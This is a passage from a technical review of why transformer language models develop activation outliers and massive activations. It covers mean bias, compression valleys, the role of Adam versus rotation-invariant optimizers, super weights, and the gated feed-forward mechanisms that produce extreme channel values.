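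A follow-up gives a formula that includes the channel explicitly. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, trace many activation outliers to an average vector that all tokens share. This average points almost exactly along the top right singular vector v₁. With l tokens, the average value in channel j is approximately

s₁β₁v₁ⱼ / √l,

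where β₁ measures how consistently the top term pushes all tokens in the same direction. In deep layers of a Qwen3-0.6B model late in training, the average accounted for about 95 percent of the squared value of a typical entry among the largest 0.1 percent. Early in training it accounted for almost none.

The singular value s₁ sets the overall scale here, and v₁ⱼ determines how much of it goes to channel j. If v₁ is spread evenly over 1,024 channels, each entry has magnitude 1/32 and every channel's average has the same magnitude. If one channel holds a quarter of the squared length of v₁, its entry has magnitude 0.5 and its average is 16 times larger than in the even case, although s₁ is the same.

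The training results also fit the view that the size of outliers is separate from their location. Training with 4-bit numbers raised the model's loss by 2.70 percent over 16-bit training. Hadamard rotations, which spread outliers over channels, reduced this gap to 2.05 percent. Subtracting the average vector reduced it to 1.19 percent, and doing both reduced it to 0.94 percent. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, rotation did not help (the gap was 1.10 percent with it and 1.03 percent without), but subtracting the average still reduced the gap to 0.81 percent.

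### How one token can create a compression valley

In an activation matrix, the explanation can also run the other way, from an extreme token to a large singular value. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, use this to explain why activations in the middle layers of language models appear compressed. They measure compression by the entropy of the spectrum,

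H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = sⱼ² ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …).

The entropy is low when one singular value dominates. A compression valley is a stretch of middle layers where the entropy drops sharply and then recovers.

Let x₀ be the vector of the first token, M its squared length, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens. If θᵢ is the angle between x₀ and token i, define

α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ.

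The theorem states that

s₁² ≥ M + αR.

The proof uses the fact that s₁² is the largest value of ‖Xw‖² over all unit vectors w. When w points along x₀, the first row contributes M and the other rows contribute ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ each, for a total of αR, so s₁² is at least M + αR. Dividing by the total squared length, M + R, gives a lower bound on p₁, the share of the top singular value.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, where the first token's vector has length 1,000 and each of the others has length 1. Even if all the others are perpendicular to the first, the top singular value accounts for at least 99.9 percent of the total squared length, so the entropy is at most about 0.2 percent of its maximum.

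Real models behave much like this example. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the theoretical bounds were nearly exact, and almost all of the top singular value came from M.

An intervention in LLaMA3 8B supports a causal link. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token, the token's vector no longer became extremely long, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Attention sinks, heads that give much of their attention to the first token, also disappeared. In other models, sinks sometimes persist without compression.

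The theorem uses only lengths and angles, so it holds for any rotation of the stream. A first token of length 1,000 might have a value of 1,000 in one channel, or plus or minus 15.6 in each of 4,096 channels. The activation matrix has the same singular values either way, provided the other tokens rotate with it. In practice, massive activations occur in a few channels, so a "compressed" representation may be mostly one token with a few extreme entries. A long token with no outlier channel could produce the same spectrum.

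The low entropy also depends very little on the directions of the other tokens. In the 1,000-token example, the other 999 tokens could all point the same way or in 999 different directions, and the entropy would change by only about 0.1 percent of its maximum. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect compression with the good performance of middle layers on classification tasks. Testing whether the other tokens have also become lower-dimensional would require computing the entropy without the first token.

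Compression can occur without the first token's vector growing. In Gemma 7B, that vector is long from the start, and the valley appears when the other tokens' vectors become shorter. The theorem covers this case because the bound on p₁ depends on the ratio of M to R, not on the absolute size of either.

No entry of a matrix can exceed its largest singular value in magnitude, so an activation matrix with extreme values must also have a large singular value. Finding the two together is therefore weak evidence that the singular value caused the extreme values.

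### Changing size and location independently

A better test would shrink a singular value without changing how localized its singular vectors are, then change only their localization. Researchers have already done part of each experiment.

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (*SINDER*, 2024) changed singular values in DINOv2, a vision model in which some image patches have abnormally long vectors, with an average length of 434 compared with 58 for normal ones. Capping the singular values of the model's weight matrices shortened the long vectors, but too low a cap damaged the image features. They then fine-tuned singular values with all the singular vectors frozen, which repaired the long vectors with little effect on classification accuracy.

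This is close to the first half of the test, but *SINDER* measured the lengths of the vectors, not how concentrated they were on particular channels. The vectors could become shorter and still be just as concentrated.

*QuaRot* uses a rotation that spreads outliers across channels but keeps the singular values. *OffQ* (2026) uses a rotation for the opposite purpose. It finds the main direction of the most extreme tokens and aligns an axis with it, which concentrates the outliers in fewer channels and makes them easier to suppress. A rotation can therefore make energy more or less concentrated across channels without changing the total.

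These experiments show that size and location are separable in a finished model, but not that they develop independently during training. A growing singular value might gradually align its singular vector with one coordinate, or something else, such as the optimizer, might cause the localization.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training two matched models, one with only a cap on its singular values and the other with only a penalty on localized singular vectors. For each model, they would measure the length of the stream vectors, the largest share of squared length in any channel, and how localized the top singular vectors are.

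If large singular values cause localization, the capped model's top singular vectors should spread over many channels. If localization has a separate cause, those vectors should remain concentrated, and the model with the localization penalty could still produce very long vectors without outlier channels. Newhouse and colleagues' models would be a useful starting point because their singular values are already constrained, so measuring the kurtosis of their residual streams would require no new training.

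## Does training single out coordinates?

Every rotated copy of a model gives the same outputs, so researchers cannot tell from the outputs whether the stored channels are special. They have to examine the stored numbers and how those numbers change under different training procedures.

If the starting weights, the normalization and the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) all treat every rotation alike, the trained model is equally likely to be any of its rotated copies. The entries of a stream vector should then look like Gaussian samples, with an average kurtosis of almost exactly 3, which can be tested.

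This argument for a kurtosis of 3 requires no assumption about features, whereas the earlier one required them to point in random directions. A kurtosis well above 3 means that something in the training setup depends on the axes.

### The 2023 experiments

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 channels. They counted any stream value with a magnitude above 6 as an outlier. In a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 20 to 60 channels of a typical layer contained at least one outlier. The activations had an average kurtosis far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

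LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, but a model that instead used RMSNorm with a single learned gain performed just as well, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails. Mean subtraction and per-channel gains are therefore not necessary for outliers. They could still contribute, because a model could have more than one source of outliers.

Another suspect was rounding. Floating-point arithmetic loses precision when it adds large and small numbers, so a model might benefit from keeping features of different sizes in different channels. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating the trained model. Random rotations tended to increase the test loss, which was about 3.02, but only by a tiny amount, much less than the variation between random seeds. The stored axes therefore gave the finished model no meaningful advantage at ordinary precision. (With the 8-bit integers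 of Shashank's chip, the choice of axes mattered a great deal.)

Rounding could still have played a role during training. To check, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in.

In one model, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the stream and undid it when writing, so the layers computed in one set of axes and the stream summed their results in another. The kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in the stream's axes, but in the layers' axes the tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model.

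With exact arithmetic, this model is the ordinary one with its stream described in different axes, so it had to have outliers along some set of axes. They appeared along the axes of the stored weights rather than the axes in which additions to the stream are computed, so rounding in those additions is an unlikely cause.

In the other model, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared a set of axes. The kurtosis of the stream was again almost exactly 3, and the tails were small even when measured in the layers' own axes. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on many layers using the same axes. This model also reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one, so a transformer can perform well without a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the alignment is more a side effect of training than something the model requires.

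Of the remaining operations, Adam depended most strongly on the stored axes. They blamed it because they had ruled out other causes, but only provisionally, since they had not trained a model without it.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. At each step, it changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

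where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

Squaring each entry causes the problem because it does not commute with rotation. Squaring the entries of (1, 0) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), but rotating before squaring gives (0.5, 0.5).

The direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. Adam moves each weight in proportion to m/√v. On the first step, m equals the weight's gradient and √v equals the gradient's magnitude, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about η, the learning rate. If the gradient for two weights is (0.6, 0.8), Adam moves both by η, along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the gradient becomes (1, 0), Adam moves by η along the first axis only, which is a step along (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves along (0.6, 0.8) in both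 cases because it multiplies the whole gradient by one number.

Muon, a newer optimizer, also commutes with rotation. It takes the SVD of the averaged gradient, G = UΣVᵀ, and uses UVᵀ as the update, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. For a matrix that writes to the stream, rotating the stream by R changes G to RG. Since RG = (RU)ΣVᵀ, the new update is RUVᵀ, the old update rotated by R.

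Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a general test for rotations that multiply the gradient on the right. An update rule that uses only the current gradient commutes with all such rotations if and only if it has the form

H(GGᵀ)G,

where H is some matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. One direction is easy to check. Replacing G with GQ leaves GGᵀ unchanged, because QQᵀ is the identity, so the update becomes H(GGᵀ)GQ. SGD and Muon pass. So does "scalar-Adam", a variant that replaces the separate values of v with one shared average. Adam, RMSProp and other optimizers that apply a nonlinear function to individual entries fail.

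Signed permutations are an exception. Reordering the entries before squaring gives the same result as reordering them afterwards, and squaring removes any sign flips. Adam therefore allows the same relabelings of the stream as an RMSNorm with unequal gains. Adam applies the same rule to every channel, but still treats the channels as a set differently from other sets of axes.

Adam might favor features that lie along an axis because it can take larger steps along them. Suppose the gradient along some direction is a steady 0.1, while in every perpendicular direction it fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the steady direction lies along one axis, both m and √v are 0.1 for that coordinate, so Adam moves by η along it at every step. If the direction is spread evenly over many coordinates, d in total, each has an average gradient of 0.1/√d and a √v of about 1. Together, their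 updates move the parameters an average of only about 0.1η per step along the steady direction.

In this example, the aligned feature grows ten times as fast. SGD would move equally fast in both cases. The calculation shows that Adam can favor alignment, but not that outlier channels form this way in real models.

### Training without Adam

Training the same model with both kinds of optimizer tests this directly. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD with momentum. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so a shorter run does not explain its lack of outliers.

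Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made a similar comparison with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model that used a single normalization gain and a modified softmax that lets an attention head give little weight to every token. They also tested their optimizer, OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back.

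| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. RMSProp divides by √v but does not average the gradient, so its result suggests that the division is a major cause of the outliers. OrthoAdam, the most informative comparison, keeps Adam's elementwise scaling and nearly matches Adam's perplexity, but it applies the scaling along different axes, and the outliers disappear. Elementwise scaling therefore produces outlier channels in this model only when it operates in the coordinates of the stored weights.

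He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found the same pattern with a rotation that changes during training. The optimizer SOAP runs Adam in coordinates that follow the main directions of the gradients. In a 125-million-parameter model, switching from Adam to SOAP lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. (Their kurtosis uses each channel's root mean square over many inputs and has a minimum of 1, so the figures are not comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.)

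A larger ε also reduced outliers. If ε is much larger than √v, the update is close to −ηm/ε, which is SGD with momentum, so increasing ε makes Adam less dependent on the coordinate axes. In the same 125-million-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered kurtosis only from 61.4 to 43.6. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10, but training became much slower.

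### Why changing the optimizer may not be enough

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent outliers at a larger scale. They made three changes to a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model:

- Muon replaced Adam, except in the embeddings, where Muon would have slowed training.
- Each normalization layer had a single gain.
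- A learned matrix followed the embedding, and another preceded the unembedding. These matrices can mix the channels, so an outlier in the embeddings need not stay in one channel of the stream.

They compared the changes in training runs of 100 billion tokens.

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 |
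| Muon and only one of the other two changes | 66.69 or 703.23 |
| All three changes | 0.04 |

Changing the optimizer for most of the weights had little effect on its own. This fits the symmetry argument, which predicts a kurtosis near 3 only if nothing in the setup depends on the axes. Here, Adam still trained the embeddings, and the normalization gains still acted on individual channels. With all three changes, a model trained on one trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers, and training took only 2 percent longer than with Adam.

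Kaul and colleagues also found evidence that outliers have more than one source. With OrthoAdam, restoring per-channel gains raised the kurtosis from 3.0 to 380.9, and using LayerNorm raised it to 188.4. Per-channel gains can therefore help produce outliers even when the main optimizer works in rotated coordinates, although outliers can also appear without these gains.

Restoring the ordinary softmax under OrthoAdam raised the kurtosis to 323.0. This result is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention scores and never on individual stream channels. In longer runs with the same combination, most of the effect was at the first token, where the kurtosis was 446.4, compared with 20.2 at the others. Softmax may have encouraged a very long first-token vector, but something else must have determined its alignment with the channels. Possible causes include rounding, the initial weights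 and the way OrthoAdam applies its rotations. Kaul and colleagues' experiments do not separate these.

Normalization can increase outliers without favoring any axes. He et al. trained transformers with Adam but without normalization layers, making other changes to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, this reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10. Outliers persisted, however, when they kept normalization but removed all its learned gains, leaving only the division by length, which commutes with every rotation. They attribute the extreme outliers of large models to an interaction between normalization and optimizers such as Adam.

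An identity in their paper suggests how this interaction might work. Let X be an activation matrix with n tokens and d channels, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. With their definition of kurtosis,

n²d × kurtosis + (the sum of squared off-diagonal entries of XᵀX) = s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + …

He and colleagues equate the sum of a kurtosis term and an off-diagonal term with the sum of squared entries of XXᵀ, which equals the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values of X. Rotating the channels cannot change this total, but it can change how the total is divided between the two terms. The off-diagonal term is never negative, so the singular values set an upper limit on the kurtosis.

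With 1,000 tokens and 1,000 channels, the limit on kurtosis is 1 if the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and 1,000 if they all point the same way. A high limit allows outlier channels but does not require them. If all tokens point the same way, the kurtosis is 1,000 when that direction lies along a single channel, but 1 when it is spread evenly over all of them.

In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the most extreme outliers (kurtosis above 1,000) also had the most similar tokens, with an average correlation that peaked above 0.8. He et al. add that the link between token similarity and outliers depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately. One explanation that fits these findings is that normalization lets token vectors become similar, which raises the limit, and Adam then aligns their shared direction with a few channels.

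### Adam also changes the spectrum

Singh shows that Adam changes both the orientation of the stream and what a model learns. If it changed only the orientation, its effects would not appear in the singular values.

Singh's experiments concern the space inside an attention head, not the residual stream. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves the product W_QᵀW_K unchanged, and therefore all the head's attention scores. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started out computing exactly the same function and saw the same data in the same order, but one started with its query and key matrices rotated.

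After a single step with Adam, the outputs of the paired models were already four orders of magnitude further apart than those of control pairs, which differed only by a tiny perturbation of the weights. By the end of training, the products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56 percent (relative to their Frobenius norm), so the two models had learned different attention patterns, not the same pattern in different coordinates. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the pairs stayed as close as the controls. Muon's pairs drifted apart later in training, but so did its control pairs, which suggests numerical error.

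The optimizers also produced different spectra. Singh measured the effective rank of the change in W_QᵀW_K during training, which indicates how evenly the change spreads over singular directions. It averaged 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam and 17.1 for Adam. One reason is that gradient descent from a small starting point grows each singular direction at a rate proportional to its size, so it learns the strongest ones first. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, which speeds up the weak directions.

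This difference in effective rank cannot identify the axes that Adam used, because rotating the finished matrices leaves the effective rank at 17.1. It also isn't a reliable sign that an optimizer depends on the axes, since Scalar-Adam commutes with rotation but accounts for about 40 percent of the increase from SGD to Adam.

In another of Singh's experiments, the task was to fill in missing entries of hyperspectral images, which contain many color bands per pixel. On one image, the effective rank of the solution was about 14 for gradient descent, 28 for Adam and 36 for Muon. Muon had the highest rank even though it commutes with rotation. On a different image, Adam's effective rank was lower than gradient descent's at small step sizes. So one cannot infer from an unusually high effective rank that a model has a privileged basis.

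Individual weights are more informative about the axes than singular values are. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models acted on outlier channels, including weights in the rows of the output and down matrices that write to those channels. A rotation would spread these weights over many rows without changing any singular value.

### How a channel becomes extreme

If Adam applies the same rule to every channel, we still need to explain why only a few become extreme. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed individual channels through training. They trained models with 51 million to 380 million parameters and analyzed saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. They took their measurements at the sink token, the token (usually the first) that receives much of the attention and has the most extreme activations.

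The extreme channels differed between random seeds.

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels |
|---|---|---|
| 51M | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia-410m | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The three Pythia runs have no channels in common. Random selection would usually give the same result, since two random sets of three channels out of 1,024 overlap less than 1 percent of the time. Both 51-million-parameter runs include channel 399. Random selection would make those two runs overlap a little under 2 percent of the time. The shared channel may well be a coincidence, but two runs are too few to be sure.

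Within each run, the largest channels settled early in training. In Pythia-410m, the three channels that were largest at the end had been the top three since about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel was first 221, then 308, then 207 from about step 5,000 of 40,000 onward. The top three also stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text.

Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of the Pythia-410m run, the sink token's activations became more concentrated, and the top three channels' share of its squared length rose from 55 to 99 percent. In a random direction with 1,024 channels, the top three would hold about 3 percent. A channel that had ranked fourth earlier in training collapsed.

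McClendon and colleagues also studied what keeps a large channel large. They trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If w stands for the weights that write to a channel and g for their gradient, the gradient makes those weights grow at a relative rate of

−(w·g) / ‖w‖².

Growth continues only if this rate exceeds the weight decay coefficient λ. In Pythia, λ was 0.01, and the rate for large channels was only about 0.0001 before Adam's division by √v. After the division, the rate was above 0.01 for large channels but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones.

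Adam's scaling therefore sustains the large channels, but the low raw rate is weak evidence that each weight must be scaled separately. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 would multiply the raw rate by 1,000 and leave Adam's updates almost unchanged, so the raw rate's size relative to λ depends on the arbitrary scale of the loss. An optimizer with one shared scale, such as scalar-Adam, might also lift the rate above λ. Comparing Adam with OrthoAdam gives better evidence about the role of separate scaling.

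Weight decay limits the size of the extreme values. When McClendon and colleagues turned it off near the peak, the typical activation size kept rising, whereas with weight decay it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate. Across runs with different values of λ, the peak of the largest activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ. A simple balance gives this result. If the growth from Adam's updates falls as c/a when the activation has size a, and weight decay pulls back with strength λa, growth stops when

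c/a = λa, or a = √(c/λ).

Quadrupling λ then halves the peak. McClendon and colleagues chose the c/a term to match the measured peaks, so this relationship is not an independent prediction of the model. The model also does not explain the later decline, during which the weights that write to the largest channel kept growing.

Training seems to regulate the length of the sink token's vector more than any particular channel. In the 51-million-parameter model, the researchers increased either the largest channel alone or the top 16 together, by amounts that lengthened the vector equally. Further training removed 73 percent of the excess length in the first case and 71 percent in the second. Rotation does not change length, so this part of the process would look the same in any set of axes. The test covers only a small model whose largest channels were still close in size, and the result may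 not apply to fully trained Pythia models, where a few channels are much larger than the rest.

The 2021 symmetry argument is right that no channel is special in advance, and the channels that become extreme vary from seed to seed. But Adam favors the stored axes as a set, so some of them usually become extreme and stay extreme for the rest of the run. Channel 357 is important in one Pythia-410m model but has no special role in the other two.

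It is still unclear why some large channels survive and others collapse. McClendon and colleagues found that Adam's scaled updates sustained both groups about equally, so the growth rate does not predict which channels survive.

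## Can one matrix's spectrum show how massive activations arise?

Massive activations are residual stream values hundreds or thousands of times the typical value. It is unclear why training picks particular channels for them, but several groups have traced the activations to the weights that produce them in finished models. We can therefore ask what an SVD of each of these weight matrices alone would have revealed.

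### One or two layers write the extreme values

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, measured what each layer adds to the residual stream in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward layers write the extreme values. Most later layers add values typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels, so the extreme values stay almost constant through the middle of the network. One or a few late layers then cancel them by writing values of the opposite sign.

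In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward layer of the second block adds the massive activations to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues saw the first token's vector become extremely long in the same layer.

Normalization also contributes to massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-4B, where they appear at layer 7. The RMSNorm just before that layer's feed-forward step gives the first token a much longer output vector than other tokens, and more of that output falls in channels with large gains. The paper concludes that the feed-forward weights are the main cause of massive activations and that normalization regulates their size. An SVD of the gate and up matrices without the gains folded in therefore omits part of the mechanism.

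### The super weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed link between massive activations and individual weights. They found that a single entry of one down matrix in Llama-7B, which has billions of weights, was essential for generating text. They called this entry a super weight.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
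|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Remove 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Remove the super weight, restore the massive activation | 50.1% | 721 |

Removing the super weight changed the model's top prediction for the next word in "Summer is hot. Winter is" from "cold", at a probability of 81.4 percent, to "the", at 9.0 percent.

Removing the weight shrank the massive activation by 75 percent. Putting the activation back recovered a little over 40 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

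Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so a list of the largest entries would not have singled it out. Yu and colleagues instead looked for a down matrix with an extreme value in both its input and its output. The input value's position gives the super weight's column, and the output value's position gives its row.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* that the effect of removing weights depends heavily on how they are selected. Removing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed caused a collapse in all five models tested, and raised OLMo-1B's perplexity 3,663-fold. Removing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect in five other models. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes for all 1,000 text samples tested.

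In another experiment, they trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights and froze the rest. OLMo-1B's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 61 percent to about 25 percent, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down matrices instead raised accuracy to 64 percent. But they again selected the largest weights by size alone, so the results are better evidence about large weights in general than about super weights.

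The published coordinates suggest that the important unit is often a whole column. Yu and colleagues list six super weights for Phi-3-mini, which lie in one column in each of two layers and in the same three rows both times. Two neurons therefore each write strongly to the same three stream channels. In OLMo-7B, all four super weights lie in row 269, each in a different layer.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks (experts), may have something similar. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal to these models.

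### A quadratic form for each channel

A single weight can have such a large effect because the neuron activation it multiplies can be enormous. The neuron's gate and up values both depend on the same input, so they can become large together.

Let h be the normalized stream vector, and let gᵢ and uᵢ be neuron i's rows in the gate and up matrices. The neuron's value is

SiLU(gᵢ·h) × (uᵢ·h), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

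SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into nearly zero. Sun and colleagues found that it changed the gate values only slightly for tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, so they replaced SiLU(z) with z. The neuron's value then becomes

(gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h) = hᵀ(gᵢuᵢᵀ)h.

After the down matrix, the output in stream channel k is

yₖ = hᵀUₖh, where Uₖ = Σᵢ W_down(k,i) gᵢuᵢᵀ.

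Each channel therefore has its own matrix Uₖ, and only its symmetric part, Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2, affects the output. Sun and colleagues computed these matrices for Llama 2 7B. Uₖ had an exceptionally large Frobenius norm in the channels with massive activations, and only in the layers that create or cancel them. In those channels, Sₖ had one eigenvalue far larger than the rest.

A single neuron can produce this pattern. Suppose one neuron dominates the sum for channel k, with gate row g, up row u and down weight w. Then Sₖ has at most two nonzero eigenvalues,

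w(g·u + ‖g‖‖u‖)/2 and w(g·u − ‖g‖‖u‖)/2.

If g and u are perpendicular, the two eigenvalues have equal size and opposite signs. If g and u point the same way, the first is w‖g‖‖u‖ and the second is zero. Sun and colleagues found that the affected channels had unusually large down weights, and that the neurons behind those weights had nearly parallel gate and up rows, which accounts for the single dominant eigenvalue.

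Call that eigenvalue λ, and let s be its unit eigenvector. The output is approximately

yₖ ≈ λ(s·h)².

Doubling the component of h along s quadruples the output. Sun and colleagues also found that the affected channels share nearly the same s, which explains why they become extreme together and in almost fixed proportions. When one neuron dominates, those proportions are the ratios of the entries in its down column.

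Finding the dominant eigenvalue requires choosing a stream channel and combining the gate, up and down matrices. The singular values of these three matrices do not determine it. For example, reordering only the rows of the up matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, because a reordering is an orthogonal transformation. But it would pair gate rows with the wrong up rows, which would generally destroy the pattern in Uₖ.

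The input must also point along s. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same linear map to it (after normalization) in every prompt. Sun and colleagues found that over 98 percent of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first, in all seven models they tested. Each layer's linear map is a sum of products of value and output matrices, so it also depends on more than one matrix.

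Massive activations can also arise without gated layers. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different feed-forward designs and recorded the largest activation in each. It was 3,818 with the usual gated layers and 3,369 with an older, ungated design. It was only 688 with purely linear layers and 637 when attention layers replaced the feed-forward layers, and the values built up over several layers. The quadratic account therefore describes how gated models produce extreme values in one step, but that mechanism isn't required for them to occur.

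### One input channel triggers the outlier

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger for massive activations to a single channel. They fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens and examined the input to the feed-forward layer that produces these activations. In one sequence, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and values between −2 and 2 in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894. Only the first token developed massive activations, which can reach about 400 in this model.

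To test whether channel 894 was responsible, Mao and colleagues generated inputs from a Pareto distribution, which occasionally produces very large values, and gave each entry a random sign. The layer produced massive activations when they swapped the largest value into channel 894, but not when they swapped it into channel 0 or 1742. In the channel 894 test, outputs grew from about 40 to about 400 as the distribution's values became more extreme. These inputs had no linguistic meaning, so the response must come from the layer's weights.

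They then worked out what happens when the value x in channel i becomes very large. Neurons with negative gate weights on that channel shut off. For the others, the gate and up values both grow in proportion to x, so their product grows as x². The layer's output approaches

x² Σⱼ αⱼωⱼ,

where ωⱼ is column j of the down matrix scaled to length 1, and

αⱼ = W_gate(j,i) × W_up(j,i) × (length of down column j)

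if the gate weight is positive, and 0 otherwise.

For channel 894, column 1417 accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of the αⱼ². The other columns together turn the predicted output by only about 0.3 degrees. Mao and colleagues measure this concentration with an entropy-based score whose maximum is 9.011. Channel 894 scores 9.009, the highest of all 2,048 channels, and the average is 2.908. These scores correspond to about 1 effective neuron for channel 894 and about 450 for an average channel. The score does not depend on the overall size of the αⱼ, so it shows that one column dominates but not that the output is large.

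Column 1417 has most of its squared length on a few stream channels, so the output does too. The table below shows results for all six models. Its last two columns compare the first token's gate values before and after SiLU, and both would be 1 if SiLU did not change the gate values.

| Model | Block | Trigger channel | Sign of trigger | Main down columns | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
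| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2nd | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2nd | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2nd | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| QwQ-32B | 5th | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3rd | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2nd | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Column 7890 in LLaMA-2-7B also contains the super weight that Yu and colleagues listed for that model two years earlier. The two groups used different methods, so the match is good evidence that they found parts of the same mechanism.

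Another experiment makes it less certain that channel 894 alone controls the effect. Mao and colleagues overwrote the first token's value in that channel and measured how much attention the token received in the next block. It received 89 percent with the original value of 8.8, and its share stayed near that level for every value down to −2.5, including zero, where the channel contributes nothing. The share fell to about 46 percent when the value was −7.5 or lower. A strongly negative value therefore shuts the mechanism down, but a high positive value does not seem necessary for the attention effect. Perhaps other channels can still activate the important neuron, or the token may need only a modest activation to attract attention.

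### A toy layer with three ordinary matrices

A small example shows how much of this the singular values leave out. In a gated layer, one neuron has gate and up weights that are both 2 on the same input channel. Its column in the down matrix has length 3 and is nonzero on only one output channel. For now, every other weight is zero.

If the input channel has a value of 9, the gate and up values are both 18. SiLU leaves the gate value almost unchanged, so the neuron's value is 18 × 18 = 324, and the output is 3 × 324 = 972. The quadratic form gives the same answer, since its eigenvalue is 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 9² = 972.

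The largest singular values of the gate, up and down matrices are only 2, 2 and 3. If the layer applied only the up and down matrices, an input of 9 would give an output of 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. The remaining factor of 18 comes from multiplying by the gate value, which no matrix's singular values can measure because it depends on the input. Reducing the input tenfold, from 9 to 0.9, reduces the output more than a hundredfold, to about 8.

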